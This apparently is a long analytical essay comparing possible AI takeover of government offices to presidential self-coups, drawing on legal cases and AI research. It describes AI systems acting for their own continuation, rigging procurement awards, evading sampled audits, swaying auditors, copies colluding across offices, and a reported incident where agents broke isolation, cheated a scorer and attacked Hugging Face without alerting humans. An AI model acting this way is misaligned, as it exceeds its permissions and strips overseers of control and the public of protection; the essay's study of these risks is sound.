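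On the majority's reasoning, an AI system can't make an official decision alone. Australia's parliament can change that, and in some fields it has. The Migration Act lets the minister arrange for a computer program to make certain decisions, which the law then treats as the minister's own. Protection under the majority's rule is also slow. Pintarich had paid within two months of the letter, but the courts took nearly three and a half years to settle that no one had made a decision.

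Courts and tribunals elsewhere have been less willing to let an organization avoid responsibility for its automated systems. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. It rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the EU's Court of Justice held that a computed credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. EU law restricts such decisions, so a bank can't avoid the restriction just by having an employee give final approval.

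### Borrowed standing

In each of these cases the system has no standing of its own, and its output has legal effect only if a person, an organization or a statute backs it. We can call this borrowed standing. People treat the output as a valid official act because it is issued under an officeholder's authority. This idea is an inference from the cases rather than an established legal doctrine, and it supports two opposite views of the danger.

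An AI system without a title arguably can't issue a valid order once its principal objects. But the principal may object late or never, and until then the system can use the principal's official standing.

To test both, suppose a ministry is buying computer hosting. An AI system drafts the specifications and scores the bids, and a procurement officer signs the award. Suppose the system has acquired its own aim of continuing to run where its reviewers can't easily reach it, so it inflates the score of the bidder whose data centre would make this possible.

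The reassuring view is right before the officer signs, because the system's ranking is only a document and nothing happens if she refuses to approve it. The system can't appeal her refusal or present itself to the supplier as the lawful buyer.

If the officer signs without noticing the inflated score, the worrying view is right. The supplier deals with the ministry, the treasury pays the ministry's bill, and nobody has reason to ask whether the officer or the software chose the winner.

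The effect of a later objection depends on when it is made. EU rules require a pause of at least ten days between notice of the award and the signing of the contract, so that losing bidders can challenge the result. An objection in those ten days can stop the contract. After that, a challenger may be able to win only damages, and the supplier has contractual rights and its own reasons to defend the deal. The officer can stop trusting the system at any time, but that doesn't undo what it has already done in her name.

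The safeguard also depends on losing bidders being free to complain. Albanian prosecutors suspect that someone kidnapped a technology entrepreneur in 2025 and threatened him with death to make him drop his appeals against more than a dozen AKSHI tenders, according to IntelliNews. The case involved no AI system, but it shows that an improper award can stand for a long time if someone silences those who would object.

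A system that uses borrowed standing often is more likely to be caught than one that uses it occasionally. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the officer checks one award in 20, chosen at random, closely enough to catch an inflated score. A system that rigs ten awards has about a 60 percent chance of escaping notice (0.95 to the tenth power). If it rigs fifty, the chance falls to about 8 percent. But if the officer is overworked and checks only one award in 100, the system can rig fifty and still have about a 60 percent chance of escaping notice. Borrowed standing is therefore most useful where human review has become a formality. A single rigged award may also be enough if it moves the system out of its reviewers' reach.

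Unlike an AI system with delegated authority, a president keeps his standing when others openly object. Peru's congress denounced Fujimori at once, but the army went on taking his orders. If an AI system's principal objected, the system would have to hide the objection, forge an approval or find another office-holder willing to sign. Delegated authority is therefore a poor basis for an open confrontation like Fujimori's, but it could work quite well for something like executive aggrandizement, in which each step is properly signed and nobody sees a reason to object.

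The argument so far assumes that people carry out the orders, but computers mostly check credentials. A payment system releases money when it receives a correctly authorized instruction. It cannot check, as the majority's test in *Pintarich* requires, whether any human being reached a conclusion. Suppose that an AI system on a general's staff sends out a deployment order in the general's name. Soldiers will probably stop if the general phones them to cancel the order, but drones will stop only if a cancelling command reaches them and their software accepts it. An objection that ends an AI system's legal standing may therefore have no practical effect until somebody also withdraws the system's permissions.

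### Could people rightly give authority to a far more capable system?

A lack of legitimacy gives people a reason to resist, but it doesn't by itself stop an order from taking effect. Whether an AI system could ever hold authority legitimately is a separate question that affects how much authority people are willing to give it. *Evaluating Bounded Superintelligent Authority in Multi-Level Governance* (Rost, 2026) considers the extreme case of a system that outperforms every human institution at any task and holds binding but limited powers.

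The most promising argument in favour comes from the philosopher Joseph Raz, who holds that an authority is legitimate if following its directives helps people do what they already have reason to do. A patient who recovers by following a doctor's orders needn't understand the pharmacology. But people must be able to judge the authority's track record for themselves, and Rost doubts that they could if the gap in ability were very large.

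Other philosophers deny that superior ability confers a right to rule. David Estlund calls the inference from expertise to authority the expert/boss fallacy, because someone may know better than you what to do without being your boss. John Rawls required that political power rest on reasons that citizens can follow. Philip Pettit holds that people are free only if nobody has the uncontrolled capacity to interfere with them. A perfectly benevolent system that could interfere at will would therefore dominate them even if it never did.

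Rost derives six necessary conditions from these and other theories: legitimacy, accountability, the ability to correct or shut down the system, non-domination, limits on the scope of its authority, and institutional resilience. The imagined system fails four of them. Better institutional design could fix some of these failures. Rost thinks two need new political theory, because citizens can't assess reasons they can't understand and can't control a ruler that permanently outperforms them.

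Rost traces these failures to the assumption, rarely stated by political theorists, that rulers and ruled have broadly comparable minds. Most citizens can't follow a central bank's economic models, but a legislature can hire other economists to check the bank's work, whereas no human expert could check a system as capable as the one Rost imagines. A second AI system might do it, though people would then have to decide whether to trust that one. Rost tries to break this regress with the condition on shutdown, which requires that the people with power to override the system be able to use that power with the abilities they already have. The six conditions are strict, and Rost concedes that existing bodies such as central banks and courts don't meet all of them perfectly.

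Self-coups suggest that a much less capable system might take power, and Raz's test is easier to apply to such a system. A tax office can compare an AI system's rulings with those of experienced staff and give the system more authority if it does well. But the office risks relying on an old record if it stops making the comparison once the system has a good reputation. Even a good record would justify only following the system's directives. It would not entitle the system to keep its authority after people decided to withdraw it, whereas an elected president normally has a right to finish the term.

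## Would people follow or obey an AI system as they do a leader?

An incumbent who attempts a self-coup can draw on partisans and loyalists. Partisans are voters who excuse a leader's abuses because he is on their side. Loyalists are the ministers, party officials and officers who carry out his orders even when failure could end their careers or put them in prison. AI systems have nothing that closely resembles either group, but they have users who grow attached to them, a strong record of changing people's minds in short conversations, and considerable public trust. These advantages would do little to keep a system in place if a court openly ordered its removal, but they could help it more if nobody realized there was anything to oppose.

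### Voters who excuse their own side

Nearly all Americans say they favour democracy. To find out how much they would give up for it, Graham and Svolik (2020), in *Democracy in America?*, asked 1,691 voters to choose between two imaginary candidates for a state legislature, 16 times each. The candidates' age, race, profession, party and policies varied at random. In seven of the pairs, one candidate had also taken an undemocratic position, such as saying that a governor from his party should ignore unfavourable rulings by judges appointed by the other party. His opponent's profile had something harmless in the same place, such as service on a scheduling committee. Because everything else about the candidates was random, any systematic difference in the votes must be due to the undemocratic position.

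Taking an undemocratic position lowered a candidate's share of the vote by 11.7 percentage points on average, from 50 percent to 38.3 percent. The drop was only 3.5 points when the candidates' parties and policies were paired as they usually are in real elections. When a Democrat faced a Republican and neither had taken an undemocratic position, 63.1 percent of respondents chose their own party's candidate. That fell to 54.8 percent when their own party's candidate had taken one, a loss of about 13 percent of the candidate's supporters.

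Graham and Svolik explain this with a simple model. On a single issue, a voter's payoff from a candidate is

−α(*x* − *c*)² − δ*M*

Here *x* is the policy the voter likes best, *c* is the candidate's policy, and α is how much the voter cares about the issue. *M* is 1 for an undemocratic candidate and 0 for any other, and δ is how much the voter cares about democracy.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an undemocratic candidate stands at 0.7 on a policy scale and his rival at 0.3, the weight on policy (α) is 1, and the penalty for undemocratic behavior (δ) is 0.1. A voter at 0.55 prefers the undemocratic candidate's policies by 0.04 points, which is less than the penalty, so this voter switches to the rival. A voter at 0.8 prefers them by 0.24 points and still votes for the undemocratic candidate. Both care equally about democracy, but the second would give up more on policy by voting for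 the rival. In the model, polarized electorates therefore punish abuses less.

One to three weeks before the experiment, the vast majority of the same respondents had correctly rated these practices as undemocratic, so ignorance doesn't explain the result. Graham and Svolik found a similar pattern in a real election. On the eve of a 2017 vote for Montana's seat in the US House of Representatives, one of the main candidates assaulted a journalist. Many people had already voted by post, which let the researchers compare those votes with the ones cast on election day. Voters punished him by crossing party lines only in politically moderate precincts.

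The abuses in the experiment were much milder than closing a congress, so we can't use it to estimate how many Americans would excuse a sudden self-coup. It is more informative about executive aggrandizement, one of the abuses that respondents punished least.

### Officials who depend on the leader

Partisans only need to keep voting as they did before, while loyalists have to act. In a sudden self-coup, the most important loyalists are soldiers. In executive aggrandizement, the leader relies more on his party to pass his laws and shield him from investigation.

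*Personalism in Democracies* (Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright, 2021) measures personalism, or how far one person dominates a governing party. Its index uses ten indicators, eight of which concern the leader's career before taking office. The two most informative are how long the leader had belonged to the party and whether he created it. Because those facts predate his time in power, abuses he commits later can't raise his score on those indicators. The paper finds that countries with higher scores are more likely to suffer democratic erosion and have more populism and polarization.

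*The Origins of Elected Strongmen* (2024) develops the argument at book length. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, summarized the research in *Democracy under Threat* (2023). According to the summary, incumbents' power grabs caused 64 percent of the democratic breakdowns of the 2010s, and coups caused the rest. Its data on parties cover 106 democracies from 1991 to 2020.

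In an ordinary party, senior politicians have their own standing and hope to lead one day, so they have reasons to stop a leader who is damaging the party. In a personalist party, their careers depend on the leader's. *Why Trump's control of the Republican Party is bad for democracy* (The Conversation) gives Turkey as an example. Erdoğan's party once included established figures such as Abdullah Gül and Ali Babacan, but he gradually replaced them with loyalists. In Hungary, Viktor Orbán changed his party's constitution so that he controlled the choice of every parliamentary candidate. By contrast, Britain's Conservatives eventually turned on Boris Johnson, as Frantz points out in the Democracy Paradox interview *Erica Frantz Says Personality Parties are Democracies' Latest Threat* (2026).

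According to the essay in The Conversation, leaders who have a personalist party are "often" successful in dismantling checks on their power, but the essay doesn't measure how much difference the party makes. Some of the link between these parties and weaker checks may also have another cause. Frantz attributes part of Bukele's rise in El Salvador to disgust with the two established parties, and such disgust could weaken a democracy whoever won.

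Frantz also thinks that many voters don't recognize an abuse and rely on politicians in their own party to judge it. That seems to conflict with what Graham and Svolik found, but their respondents judged each practice on paper, with no trusted politician telling them it was necessary to save the country. On either account, a leader benefits from having prominent people vouch for him.

An AI system has no party and can't offer anyone a seat in parliament. Its closest equivalent to a loyalist may be an agency head who has staked their reputation on it, or a supplier whose income depends on it. These people have reasons to play down its faults and argue for keeping it, but they are much less likely to defy a court for it.

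### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

The best-known case of people siding with an AI model against the company that controlled it concerns GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. It was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, but restored it after users protested. On 29 January 2026 the company announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and did so on 13 February.

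Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, used another OpenAI model to classify 61,846 original X posts with the hashtag #keep4o from August 2025 to March 2026. Among the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37 percent mentioned trust, emotional support or an ongoing relationship, 31 percent mentioned the way it responded, and 29 percent mentioned users' rights. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) analyzed 1,482 posts and found signs of a personal bond in about 27 percent and of practical dependence in about 13 percent. Some users grieved intensely. One Japanese user quoted in *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) compared the model to "a friend of my heart" and reported crying all morning.

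The protest had an effect, since GPT-4o stayed in ChatGPT for about six months after its first removal. But it was small for a product with hundreds of millions of users. The posts came from only 6,270 accounts, which averaged almost ten posts each, though many other users may have felt the same without posting. Posting peaked around the final retirement, but OpenAI still retired the model.

The protesters also acted like customers who accept that a company has the power to decide and want it to decide differently. Wu describes them circulating petitions, organizing the community and trying to attract attention. Loyalists in a self-coup, by contrast, refuse to accept the decision. The people best placed to defy OpenAI were its own staff, who ran the model, and at least one of them publicly hoped that the model would die soon.

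There is no evidence that GPT-4o planned or directed any of this. But *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) relays one researcher's warning that a model optimized for emotional attunement can lead its users to oppose its withdrawal. Training a model to please people may therefore make it harder to retire, even if nobody intends this and the model has no aims of its own.

### How well AI systems persuade

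*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest set of experiments on AI persuasion. In these experiments, 76,977 British adults each talked with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. The researchers instructed the models to argue for a particular position, and participants rated their agreement with it from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The most advanced models shifted opinion by roughly 9 to 12 points compared with a control group. A month later, 36 to 42 percent of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

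The models persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one point. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their factual claims less accurate.

A later study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared AI systems with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who chose the issues and were paid to prepare. The AI systems still shifted opinion by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Their replies averaged 294 words and began almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. Its advantage seems to come from the volume of its arguments, which is quite different from the devotion that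 Weber called charisma.

Changing people's opinions also does not necessarily change what they do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models could get people to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. Across two experiments with 14,779 British adults, a conversation with a model raised the signing rate by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points. But the versions of the conversation that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 in one experiment and 0.18 in the other, and neither was statistically distinguishable from zero. The increase in signing came mostly from people who already supported the cause, and the researchers note that signing a petition takes little effort.

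All of these participants had agreed to talk to a chatbot in a paid study. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested something closer to everyday use in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot and gave 3,160 American voters four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot quietly argued against each user's view of universal basic income (regular government payments to everyone) whenever it could do so naturally in the conversation. Another group used an ordinary version and then had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued the point.

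Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while one open conversation moved it by 0.36. On a hypothetical ballot, those shifts would be about 1 and 21 percentage points.

Part of the reason is that openings were rare, and 40 percent of the group never saw basic income mentioned. But that can't be the whole explanation. Being in the group raised a person's chance of hearing at least one argument for the assigned side by 51 percentage points. Dividing 0.034 by 0.51 gives an effect of about 0.07 on the people the arguments reached, which is still only a fifth of the open conversation's effect. A passing remark apparently persuades much less than a sustained argument. Users in the group also noticed, rating the chatbot as slightly more biased than other users did, and they were less willing to recommend it.

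An AI system would therefore find it hard to build a popular following by slipping arguments into ordinary conversations. It might have more success persuading officials. If a manager asks a system whether the agency should widen the system's permissions, the manager has already brought up the subject and expects a long, detailed answer. Hackenburg and colleagues raise a similar possibility, that AI systems with misaligned objectives could sway the people who audit them. The experiments on British adults don't show how well this would work on a trained auditor with access to other evidence. Still, a system might gain more by persuading one such person than by making a million users mildly sympathetic.

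A movement also needs more than many persuaded individuals, because people, like the officers in Singh's theory of coups, are readier to take a risk if they expect others to join them. A private conversation with a chatbot can change someone's mind without giving them any reason to expect a crowd to turn up. Leaders create that expectation with rallies, broadcasts and party branches. An AI system could try to do the same through messages, but these would be public, so its opponents could see them too.

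### Trust and compliance

The Collective Intelligence Project surveys people around the world about AI. Its *2025 Global Dialogues Index* reports that 58 percent of people trust AI chatbots more than their elected representatives, a result that many commentators repeated. Project Liberty's *Who do you trust more* (2025) reports the finding differently: 58 percent trusted their chatbot to act in their best interests, and 28 percent trusted elected officials to do so. The second version is probably right, because Tech and Social Cohesion's *More people trust chatbots than elected leaders* reports a gap of 30, the difference between those two shares. It puts the sample at 1,052 people in 68 countries.

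People rated chatbots and politicians separately, so the ratings don't show that 58 percent would choose the chatbot over the politician. Only 38 percent thought AI would make better decisions on their behalf than government representatives, according to the Collective Intelligence Project, whose post also gives a lower figure of 50 percent for trust in chatbots. *Is it ok for politicians to use AI?* reports similar reluctance in Britain and Japan, where survey respondents were open to members of parliament using AI as a tool but strongly resisted handing democratic decisions to machines.

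Project Liberty rightly calls the comparison between chatbots and officials "apples-to-oranges". A chatbot helps one person at a time and rarely has to refuse someone in order to help somebody else, whereas a politician who raises a tax or closes a hospital can't avoid favoring some people over others. Trust is also a poor guide to obedience. Even if only 28 percent of people trust elected officials to act in their interests, most of the others still pay their taxes and stop for the police.

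Experiments on whether people do what a machine tells them are more relevant, although most involve robots and harmless tasks. *A Matter of Height* (2025) adopts a definition of compliance as doing what someone has asked while having the option to refuse. A soldier or clerk under orders is less free to refuse, so compliance in a laboratory is only loosely related to obedience in a chain of command.

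Experiments on whether people obey robots have had mixed results, according to a short review in *Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality* (2025). When Cormier and colleagues asked people to do a tedious computer task, participants protested significantly more to a robot than to a human experimenter. Jois and Wagner found that people were less likely to comply with punishments from a robot and might not accept its authority to punish. But Sembroski and colleagues found that participants were more likely to comply with a robot if they believed it had more authority than the experimenter. In another experiment, people working with a human and a robot were more influenced by whichever had authority.

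These results suggest that people respond to the position others have given a machine, which fits the idea of borrowed standing. An employee will probably follow an AI system's instructions if the boss has said to do so. If the boss later says to stop, the employee's choice may depend on whether the boss or the system seems to rank higher. This is a reason to be cautious about grand titles such as minister, even for a system without legal power. However, nobody in these experiments risked prison, and the resistance to punishment suggests that people would balk at an AI system's orders to use force against others.

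### Could an AI system manage without followers?

An AI system might not need the kind of support that a president needs, although the case so far assumes that it would. A takeover that never became an open contest could perhaps rely on passive users, paid helpers and people who don't know whom they are serving.

Passive users are the easiest supporters to find. They support an AI system roughly as partisans support an incumbent, by carrying on as before. Graham and Svolik's model offers a way to think about this if we replace policy with convenience. An agency whose AI system clears a year's backlog of claims has a lot to lose by switching it off over a suspicious log entry. Its managers may care as much about proper controls as anyone else and still decide to wait. People can support the system in this way without liking it, and their support grows as the alternatives disappear. But passive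 users won't actively help the system by moving equipment or keeping auditors out of the building.

An AI system with access to money could pay people for that sort of work, for example to rent premises or install hardware. It might also raise the money itself. In the last of their experiments comparing AI with expert persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate to Save the Children. Donors had good reason to trust such a famous charity, so an unknown cause would probably do worse. But people who do a job for the fee will usually stop when the police start asking questions, whereas a loyalist may keep going because his own future depends on the leader's survival.

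People who don't know whom they are serving have no such fear. The officer who signs a rigged contract award is one example, and someone who joins a campaign for their own reasons could be another. The petition experiments show that AI is good at getting people to act on views they already hold. A system facing withdrawal could therefore look for users who already wanted to keep it and encourage them to complain. That is a small request, and the system wouldn't have to win anyone over to the cause of AI first.

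That is a plausible way to delay a decision, but signing a petition or giving to charity is a much smaller act than helping to disable a safeguard. It also works only while the helpers don't know what they are helping to do. Once a court or a minister publicly orders the system's removal, they have to decide whether to continue, and most of them have no stake in keeping it running. An AI system with no equivalent of Fujimori's officers would have to finish before anyone raised the alarm, hand the remaining work to copies of itself, or serve a human leader with his own loyalists.

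## What changes when one AI system works in many offices at once?

A president who attempts a self-coup holds one office and needs help from people in many others. An AI model may already be in those other offices. A tax agency, a procurement office and an army staff can each run a copy (a running instance) of the model, and all the copies can share the same weights, the numbers that store what the model learned in training. If copies tend to make similar choices, offices that are legally separate might act together in practice. This would make a takeover easier if it requires every office to go along, but would make trouble less likely if a single rogue office is enough to cause it.

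### Why different people hold different offices

Dividing power among offices protects people only if officials are sometimes willing to block one another. In 1788, while defending the draft US constitution, James Madison argued that each department needed legal means of resisting the others, and that the people who ran it needed personal motives for doing so. "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition," he wrote. A judge, for example, defends the court's powers partly because they are her own, and she is freer to do so if the legislature can't cut her pay.

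Interests differ inside the executive branch too, even where everyone answers to one chief. Auditors build careers on finding what spending departments would rather hide. Lawyers and officers may refuse an illegal order because they could go to prison for obeying it. As a Lawfare article on "AI henchmen" points out, nobody can meaningfully punish an AI system, so that reason for refusing disappears when one takes over the job.

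Suppose that copies of one model draft payments in a spending department, check them in the audit office and advise the lawyers on whether the payments are legal. If the model is inclined to overlook something in the first office, it is probably inclined to overlook it in the other two. The statutes and the audit office's powers are unchanged, so the offices still have the legal means to resist one another, but they may no longer have different motives. That last point is an inference from the copies' shared weights, and it depends on how alike copies are when they have different jobs.

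Legal scholars have raised a version of this worry in which a president benefits. Alan Rozenshtein, in a post for LawAI, argues that AI could serve as the president's "cognitive proxy" in decisions throughout the executive branch. He thinks the limits on presidents have always been mostly practical, and Lawfare quotes him as saying that one person can't supervise 400 agencies. A model with its own aims might also escape this limit, because its copies would already share its inclinations and need less supervision.

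It is hard to tell how close any government is to having one AI system work in many offices. The US executive branch listed 3,611 uses of AI in April 2026, about half of them in operation or in trials, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump promised to drain the swamp. AI is making it unfireable*. That count doesn't show how many rely on the same model. But *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) puts the combined market share of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google at 80 percent. If ten offices bought in those proportions, eight would depend on these three firms, and at least three would share a supplier.

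### A toy model with ten offices

Suppose a plan fails if any one of ten offices refuses, and each office goes along with probability 0.8 (an invented figure). If ten officials decide independently, the chance that all of them go along is 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.11. If ten copies of one AI system hold those offices and always choose alike, they are in effect making one decision, so the chance is 0.8.

Real copies would fall somewhere in between. Let *p* be the chance that any one office goes along, *n* the number of offices, and *r* the chance that all the offices share a single choice. The rest of the time they choose independently. The chance that every office joins is then

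*r*·*p* + (1 − *r*)·*p*ⁿ

If the choice is only half shared (*r* = 0.5), the plan's chance of success is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.11, or about 0.45. That is roughly four times its chance with independent officials.

Using identical copies raises the risk when every office must take part, but lowers it when one rogue office is enough to do the damage, perhaps by leaking a database. If each office goes wrong with probability 0.2, the chance that at least one of ten independent officials goes wrong is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.89. With ten identical copies, it is 0.2.

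In the second case, an average of two offices in ten go wrong, whether they are staffed by independent officials or identical copies. With independent officials, the number will usually be one, two or three, while with copies it will be either none or ten. People also learn from small scandals where their controls are weak, and a government staffed by identical copies might get no such warning before its first failure, which would then happen everywhere. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (2026) draws the same distinction for finance, also with invented numbers. It finds that a fault stays local when each agent has its own model but reaches every agent at once when they share one.

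A self-coup is closer to the first case than to the second, though it rarely needs everyone. Two of Fujimori's ministers resigned and he won anyway. Suppose six offices out of ten are enough. If each goes along with probability 0.8, independent officials reach that number about 97 percent of the time, compared with 80 percent for identical copies, so sameness hurts the plan slightly. But if each goes along with probability 0.2, independent officials reach it only 0.6 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for identical copies. Sameness helps a takeover most when each office would probably refuse on its own, which is also when dividing power among many offices ought to work best.

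### How alike models are

Correlated behaviour is the tendency of copies, or of similar models, to make the same choice or the same mistake in the same situation. Researchers often call the wider condition algorithmic monoculture, after the farming practice of planting a single crop. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that firms hiring with the same algorithm can end up worse off as a group, even if the algorithm is more accurate than each firm's own judgement. By contrast, *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), a later paper on hiring, finds that monoculture seems to pose no grave risk to overall welfare in its model of the market. Neither paper deals with offices meant to check one another, where agreement can itself be the problem.

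Buying different models for different offices reduces correlated errors less than one might expect. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of hundreds of language models to multiple-choice questions. They looked at cases where two models were both wrong, since two good models will agree on right answers anyway. In these cases, pairs of models on one public leaderboard of 71 picked the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. On another leaderboard, with 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 percent.

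We can apply those results to the toy model. If two models share a choice with probability *r* and otherwise agree only by luck, the first leaderboard implies an *r* of about 0.4 and the second about 0.34. An *r* of 0.4 would give ten offices a 0.38 chance of all joining, more than three times the chance for independent officials. This comparison is rough because some wrong answers are tempting to anyone, and because choosing the same wrong answer in a test is very different from joining a plot.

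Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Offices that each buy the best model available may therefore get models that make similar mistakes, even if they buy from different companies. The models in the study are now old, so the exact figures may differ for newer ones.

In the same paper, Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which each firm interviews the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms chose at random, fewer than 1 in 300 applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about one in five got none. An applicant needs only one firm to disagree with the rest, much as a citizen may need only one office to object to an unlawful order.

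Copies can also fail in different ways, which would make it hard for them to carry out a long plan together. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) splits a model's errors into bias, the mistakes it makes every time, and variance, the mistakes that change from one attempt to the next. Copies would share the bias. The study finds that models become less consistent the longer they reason, and that as models improve, they become more consistent on easy tasks but less consistent on hard ones. Taking over a government is a hard task that requires a lot of reasoning. If the findings carry over to it, ten copies might form ten different plans and get in one another's way.

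### Copies as substitutes for co-conspirators

A human plotter has to recruit people, and any of them may talk. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a plotter must approach nine officials and that each has a one in ten chance of reporting the plot. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9⁹, or about 61 percent. Even willing officials may hold back until they know what their colleagues will do, as officers in Peru or Guatemala might have.

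An AI system with copies in the other nine offices might avoid both problems. Each copy can treat its own choice as evidence of what the others will choose, so it might not need to send any messages that an investigator could find. This would work only if the copies had the same goal and recognized that they did, and the evidence on both points is mixed.

Most models don't seem to regard their copies as themselves by default. In *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026), fewer than 1 percent of responses from the original models judged an identical deployment to be the same self. Researchers then trained variants to identify with their weights, their goal or their preferences, and the share rose to between 70 and 83 percent. A variant trained to identify with its weights at first opposed their deletion, but accepted it when an identical copy would continue elsewhere. Nothing in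 the training concerned spreading copies, yet the trained variants came to favour having more of them. A supplier might therefore accidentally create a sense of common identity among copies by how it describes to a model what that model is.

Cooperation doesn't require that sense of identity, though. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) had nine models play the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. When the models were told nothing about the other player, all but one older model betrayed it essentially every time. Six of the nine cooperated every time when told that the other player was 100 percent similar. Their written reasoning was mostly selfish. They expected a player who thinks as they do to make the same choice, so cooperating would leave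 them better off.

Two of the other models didn't follow this pattern. A small GPT model betrayed at every level of similarity, and a small Claude model cooperated most at 80 percent similarity but never at 100 percent. Cooperation also became much harder with more than two players. The paper's formal theory suggests one reason. For *n* players with similarity *b*, it guarantees a result within 1 − *b*ⁿ⁻¹ of the best shared outcome, measured as a fraction of the range of payoffs. At a similarity of 0.95, the maximum shortfall is 5 percent for two players and 37 percent for ten, so small differences between copies in ten offices could add up.

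Another set of experiments tests whether copies can find one another when their instructions forbid it. Tan, Olhava and colleagues (2026), in *More than Independent*, gave copies of a model a quiz, with only half the answers in each copy's private notes. The copies could write on a shared wiki with no search function or list of pages, so a copy could read another's note only by guessing the page's exact title. The prompt banned sharing answers and did not mention that the other players were copies.

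Averaged over five models, the share of missing answers that copies obtained this way rose from 17 percent with 2 copies to 56 percent with 128. With 128 copies, the share ranged from 13 to 93 percent depending on the model. Copies of one model tend to think of the same title, and the more copies there are, the more likely it is that one has already written there. In the largest groups, most models also colluded more than their behaviour in pairs would predict, apparently because copies responded to what many others had written. Across a wider set of 14 models, more capable models did not collude more.

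The closest thing to a real case of one AI system working in many offices at once happened in July 2026, while OpenAI was running tens of thousands of AI agents through a set of hacking tests. OpenAI intended to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two organizations that study AI risk, examined the records on OpenAI's premises (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). About 95 percent of the agents were copies of one unreleased research model, and nearly all the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

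The agents had many different tasks, and each one's instructions covered only its own. Yet of the 533 agents active on their message board during the attack, over 90 percent quickly joined in. Some gave up their remaining chance of completing their own task to gather information for the others. Many recognized in their reasoning that the attack was outside their instructions, but the investigators found only one that decided to stay out entirely and none that alerted a human. In the toy model's terms, this looks like an *r* close to 1 among copies that could see what the others were doing.

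Several facts make it less alarming as a precedent for government offices. The 1,200 were a small minority of the agents that OpenAI launched, and many had got there because their tasks were impossible and they were looking for a way to cheat. Once they believed that the same automated scorer was blocking all of them, they could help themselves by helping the group. Among 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, an AI classifier identified 97 as interested in the scorer and 21 as wanting to help other agents. A researcher also told the investigators that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases. Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on AI agents to read the records, which they list as a limitation.

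Copies of the model in ten ministries would mostly face different problems. But a decision to replace the model could be an obstacle they all shared, as the scorer was in July. They would treat it as an obstacle only if they wanted to continue, either for its own sake or to finish their work. The July incident didn't require a lasting ambition of that kind, only a strong drive to complete the task.

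Models from different suppliers have so far behaved quite differently. In *Frontier LLM Agents Voluntarily Communicate (Similar to Human Social Learning)*, Eichhorn, Schirmer and colleagues (2026) gave five copies of a model the same set of mathematical tasks and told them that a message board existed, without asking them to use it or mentioning other agents. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra posted about 35 messages per run and Google's Argon 4 about 29, while three of Anthropic's four models posted none. The models that posted broke no rule. In further tests, models that gained from sharing posted less when their tasks had less in common.

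### Different suppliers, instructions and permissions

A government can choose how alike its offices are. Suppose, as an idealization, that copies of one model always choose alike while different models choose independently. Spreading ten offices over more models then has these effects in the toy model:

| Models in use | Chance that all ten offices join, at 0.8 each | Chance that at least one goes wrong, at 0.2 each |
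|---|---|---|
| One, in all ten offices | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Two, in five offices each | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| Five, in two offices each | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Ten, in one office each | 0.11 | 0.89 |

Using a variety of models lowers one risk and raises the other, so it makes more sense to use different models in offices that check one another than to buy as many models as possible. A hundred benefit offices doing the same work could share a model, while the auditors who inspect them use a different one. A single independent person in the right place can matter even more. If nine offices run one model and the tenth is run by an official who would join only one time in ten, the chance that all ten join falls from 0.8 to 0.08. This assumes the official sees more than the file the model prepared for her.

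Tan and colleagues found that groups mixing two models colluded less than the weighted average of the two models working alone. When both models took the same quiz, their copies picked different page titles and formed separate communities. Collusion fell because each model's copies failed to guess where the other's would write, so a public message board would have removed the benefit. In the July incident, copies of two models used the same board and joined the same attack, although one supplier had trained both models.

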